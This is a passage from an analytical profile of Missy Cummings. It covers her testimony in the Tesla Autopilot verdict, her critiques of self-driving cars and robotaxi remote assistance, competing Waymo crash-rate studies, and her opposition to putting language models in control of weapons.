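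Bloom admitted all four opinions in a 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. The ruling meant that Cummings's methods were reliable enough for a jury to hear her opinions, but it did not settle whether Cummings was right. Bloom did exclude an opinion on inadequate training from the plaintiffs' other main expert, Alan Moore, because he had not explained its basis.

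At the trial, Cummings told jurors that McGee had treated the car as his copilot, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025). She said the manual was hard for drivers to access, and that Tesla knew before the crash that drivers were ignoring its warnings. Asked why the company had not used geofencing, she said she believed it was trying to sell more cars, though a human factors engineer has no special authority on a company's motives.

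In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot. It is unclear from the verdict how much the jurors relied on Cummings, since they also heard from Moore and saw evidence about Musk's public promises and Tesla's handling of the crash data.

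When Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, it attacked her testimony again, calling her opinions and Moore's "rank speculation" (Tesla, 2025). It argued that no car on sale in 2019 had all the features they wanted, and that tests of the most advanced models showed none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. This is a serious objection to the claim that better automatic braking would have prevented the deaths and injuries. It is a weaker objection to the case for geofencing and driver monitoring, which might have changed McGee's behaviour before he dropped the phone. But the plaintiffs' experts conceded that switching Autopilot off would not have stopped him from accelerating, and he could have been just as distracted without it.

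Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July, as Electrek reported in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $128 million. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief the same day, asking the court to reject any duty on carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. That brief bears more directly on Cummings's evidence than the states' brief does. The appeal was still pending that summer.

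## George Mason University: research, public positions and present roles

Cummings's assignment at NHTSA probably ended in late 2022, because George Mason University described it as past when it announced her appointment in January 2023. She told the university that government departments had "a genuine technical illiteracy problem", because people were buying and overseeing AI without learning how it is built or where it fails. She first noticed this on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. Her remedy was a degree programme in designing and deploying AI, open to students of policy, law and public health as well as engineers.

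Cummings is now a professor in the departments of mechanical engineering, electrical and computer engineering, and computer science at George Mason University, where she holds the First American Bank Chair and directs the Mason Autonomy and Robotics Center, according to her university profile. She also directs the university's Responsible AI Program, according to *Mary Cummings, PhD* from the Virginia Academy of Science, Engineering, and Medicine, of which she is a member.

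Cummings is a fellow of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics and of the Royal Aeronautical Society, and a commissioner on the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, according to FirstNet's speaker biography, *Missy Cummings*. She co-chaired World Economic Forum councils on AI and robotics in 2017 and on autonomous mobility in 2023. In 2023 she was also on a National Academies committee on AI for scientific discovery.

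### Five lessons from self-driving cars

In a July 2023 article for IEEE Spectrum, Cummings drew five lessons from her time at NHTSA. She started from the claim that the AI in cars works on the same principles as ChatGPT, since both use patterns in their training data to guess what should come next.

Cummings argued that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer. NHTSA reported only that driver error was the last event in the chain leading to 94% of crashes, but supporters of self-driving cars often cite the figure as the share of crashes that drivers cause. One of her examples was a TuSimple lorry that drove itself into a concrete barrier in April 2022. In a lecture that December, she blamed a lorry crash, probably the same one, on software that had failed to clear a memory buffer, according to the minutes in PSW Science's *Self-Driving Cars* (2023).

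Her second lesson was that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. Her main example was phantom braking, and in the lecture she described a car that braked suddenly in San Francisco's Bay Bridge tunnel and caused a pile-up. The third lesson was that estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi turning left predicted that an oncoming Prius was about to turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The robotaxi stopped in the middle of the junction and the Prius hit it, injuring people in both cars.

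The last two lessons concern cars already on the road. Models need maintenance because streets change. The Cruise car that ran into an articulated bus in 2023 had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to predict where the back would be. Companies also have to consider the whole traffic system. Stopping is sensible when one car has a problem, but 20 Cruise cars that stopped after losing contact with their operations centre trapped a driver in a traffic jam.

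These cases show how self-driving cars fail, but not how often. The comparison with ChatGPT doesn't fit all of them, since an uncleared memory buffer is an ordinary programming mistake, not a bad statistical guess. And once a company finds a software error, it can correct it in every car, whereas human drivers go on making the same mistakes. Cummings called it irresponsible to demand a ban on AI, or even a pause. She wanted regulators to issue permits that limit where and how such systems operate, rather than take the cars off the road.

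### Do robotaxis crash more often than people?

In *Identifying Research Gaps through Self-Driving Car Data Analysis* (October 2024), Cummings and Bauchwitz tried to measure how often self-driving cars crash. They combined crash reports from NHTSA and California with mileage data from state and federal agencies. Cummings discussed the paper in early 2025 in the Center for Auto Safety's podcast episode *Missy Cummings*. The host said the paper had found that Waymo's cars, and people driving for Uber and Lyft, crashed about six times as often as ordinary drivers.

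Cummings accepted that summary. She thought the ride-hail drivers crashed more because they must keep checking their phones to accept jobs. She said it was undeniable that Waymo's cars were not safer than human drivers, but also that nobody could make a definitive comparison until the cars had driven at least 250 million miles. Those statements are hard to reconcile, because Waymo had driven only about 50 million miles without a driver by the end of 2024, which by her standard was too few to show whether its cars were safer.

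*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the most detailed independent study, reached the opposite result. It compared Waymo with human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024, leaving out motorways. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Per million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, while human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

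How Waymo compares with human drivers depends heavily on which crashes a study counts. Until June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report almost any contact, including scrapes that a human driver would never report. Teoh and colleagues therefore read Waymo's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of the 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars on public roads in their sample, only 64 met that standard. Counting just those 64 makes Waymo look much safer than human drivers, but counting all 372 would have put its rate at about 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate.

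The stricter count is fairer because the human figures also leave out minor scrapes, but it relies on judgement. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if Teoh and colleagues had wrongly rejected about 139 of the 308 crashes they excluded, or 45%. To check their judgements, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found such signs in 16% of all the crashes they had rejected. The check is imperfect because companies write the accounts and often omit details, but an error of 45% seems unlikely.

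Crash rates also vary by company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco Waymo crashed less often than human drivers, while Cruise crashed significantly more often. Many of Cummings's examples from 2022 and 2023 involve Cruise, which General Motors closed in December 2024. These examples are good evidence against Cruise's cars but weaker evidence against Waymo's.

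Waymo's own researchers have published similar comparisons. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo's safety page reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, close to the 81% in the IIHS study. Both figures rely on mileage that only Waymo can supply, which makes their agreement less convincing.

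Injury figures also make robotaxis look safer than they are, because the cars often drive empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort crash reports from all operators and estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between crashes of self-driving and human-driven cars.

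Cummings's 2023 claim that self-driving cars had rear-end collisions at twice the human rate does not hold for Waymo in these data. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, although the margin of error just includes no difference. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human-driven cars did.

Her threshold of 250 million miles makes more sense for deaths. Human drivers in these cities would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but human drivers would also have none about a third of the time. By February 2026 Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week, so it has probably passed 250 million since then. Human drivers would be expected to have five or six fatal crashes over that distance, which is enough for a first comparison.

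### What military drones suggest about robotaxis

These statistics don't show how much help the cars get from people. Cummings had publicly warned against allowing remotely controlled vehicles on public roads, according to her interviewer at the Carnegie Council (2021). In 2026 she argued in IEEE Spectrum that robotaxi companies were repeating mistakes the US military had made with its first drones. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) summarised her five points.

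Her argument covers both teleoperation and remote assistance. In teleoperation, a person steers the vehicle and controls its speed from a distance in real time. In remote assistance, the person answers a question or suggests a path, and the car does the driving. Tesla told Senator Edward J. Markey that its staff could drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office's report on seven companies. Waymo says its staff provide only remote assistance.

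Latency is her first concern. The military learned that communication delays make vehicles hard to control remotely, and robotaxis depend on mobile networks that can be patchy. In one case a Waymo agent told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video feed, but it had already turned red. Cummings thinks it would help if Waymo moved the agents it employs in the Philippines closer to the cars. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from abroad. Research suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Markey's office found no study that sets a limit for remote assistance. At Waymo's typical delays, the agent would have seen the wrong colour only if the light had just changed, so an unusually slow connection or the agent's thinking time may have contributed more than distance.

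She also criticises workstation design. Confusing controls caused many drone crashes, and in one case operators shut down the engine when they meant to launch a missile. Some companies now run automated shuttle buses with ordinary video game controllers, which Cummings says can cause mode confusion. She considers it a factor in a recent shuttle crash in Orlando. Her criticism concerns teleoperation and offers little evidence about Waymo's workstations.

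She argues that remote operators can be bored on a quiet day and overwhelmed in an emergency, as in her drone experiments. For example, she told Physics Today that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked the streets because they were waiting for responses from their remote operators.

Training for the people who assist robotaxis is less regulated than it was for drone crews. The military changed its courses once it understood what skills drone work required, but no rule sets qualifications for robotaxi assistants. Waymo retrains its agents every six months. Agents abroad need a local driving licence but not an American one, and Markey's office found no other company with a similar policy.

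Her last point is about contingency planning. A drone that loses contact may fly itself to a safe area or land. Robotaxi companies told Markey's office that their cars also have a fallback, usually pulling over. That may work for a single car, but the San Francisco power cut suggests it can fail when a whole fleet has trouble at once.

On the podcast she added that remote staff need an emergency stop button, which is standard in robotics. She thought one could have helped in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet, as Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts. Remote staff would have had very little time to notice and press the button, though, so better detection in the car might have helped more.

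### Waymo's reply

Waymo answered criticism of its remote staff in February 2026, when members of Congress were also asking about them. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), another former naval aviator, who had flown F-14s and F/A-18s, called the comparison with aircraft dispatch "wrong". Dispatchers follow a flight from beginning to end, whereas Waymo's agents answer questions that a car sends them and do not watch the cars continuously. The car can reject their advice. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Waymo also told Markey that some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but that this had happened only in training.

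This is a good answer to the charge that people secretly drive Waymo's cars. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, also compares the agents' work to air traffic control and contrasts it with Chinese companies whose staff can take over the driving. But the cars can still follow bad advice. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent, even though the software can reject advice. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that remote staff are in practice drivers, even if they never steer. That stretches the word "driver", but in the school bus case the agent did influence a decision that a driver would normally make.

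Waymo's staffing figures can also be put into the basic fan-out formula. With 3,000 cars and 70 agents, each agent covers about 43 cars, or fewer when some are parked. If a request took one minute to answer, each car would have to drive for about 42 minutes between requests:

43 = 42/1 + 1

That could work well on an ordinary day, but in a power cut all 43 cars might ask for help at once, and the last would wait 42 minutes. The one-minute figure is only an illustration, because none of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often their cars need help. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether 70 agents are enough.

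### Testing whether cars detect pedestrians

Cummings has also tested driver assistance. On a test track, her team drove several recent car models at 40 mph towards an inflatable dummy, with the automated driving on and nobody's hands on the wheel. They repeated the test a couple of hundred times. She told Physics Today in September 2026 that one system on the market could not reliably detect a pedestrian.

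Cummings did not name the system or give its failure rate, so the result is a warning about one product and can't be used to rank cars. It also isn't evidence against every kind of driver assistance. Cummings considers automatic braking and blind-spot warnings essential because they stay in the background until the driver needs them. She objects to convenience features that change lanes or take exits because they encourage drivers to stop watching the road.

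On the podcast she proposed a two-stage test that self-driving cars would have to pass before being sold. The software would first have to classify a set of still images correctly, and the car would then have to detect objects while moving. American carmakers currently certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can order a recall if a defect appears later. Cummings wants approval in advance, following the aviation model she had recommended to the Senate. Companies could easily prepare for a fixed set of images, so the second stage would probably be more informative.

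### Generative AI in weapons and reactors

Cummings is more categorical about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. She told Physics Today that "there has never been a worse idea" than letting large language models control weapons. She also opposes putting them in nuclear reactors. She considers them too unpredictable for either use. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, which helps with creative work but is dangerous where a wrong answer could kill people.

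Cummings called neural networks "nondeterministic by design", which isn't quite right. Much of the variation comes from a step that picks each word partly at random, and engineers can turn that step off. The model will then usually give the same answer to the same input. But that answer may still be wrong, and a small change in wording can alter it, as she pointed out in 2023. Turning off the randomness therefore doesn't show that the systems are safe enough for weapons.

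Another option is for the model to recommend an action and a person to approve it. Cummings's research on automation bias gives reason to doubt that this would be enough.

She objects to this kind of AI, not to all military automation. In a 2017 Chatham House paper, she argued that banning an autonomous technology for military use might not be practical, because equivalent or better versions could be commercially available.

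### Her forecast for self-driving cars

In 2023 Cummings said cars able to drive themselves in all conditions would not arrive in her lifetime. In her lecture that December, she saw some promise in slow shuttles and local food deliveries but doubted that fully autonomous vehicles would soon be common for long-distance travel.

Robotaxis have since grown well beyond those uses, and by February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week. Cummings still says there is "no such thing as truly self-driving cars", because remote operators are "babysitting" all of them. By that definition, a car that needed remote help once a year would not count as self-driving, so the claim is very hard to disprove.

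Her forecast about driving in all conditions is easier to test, and robotaxis have not disproved it. Waymo designs its cars to drive without a human only within set limits, such as particular areas and weather. But she appears to have underestimated how useful a car could be within those limits.
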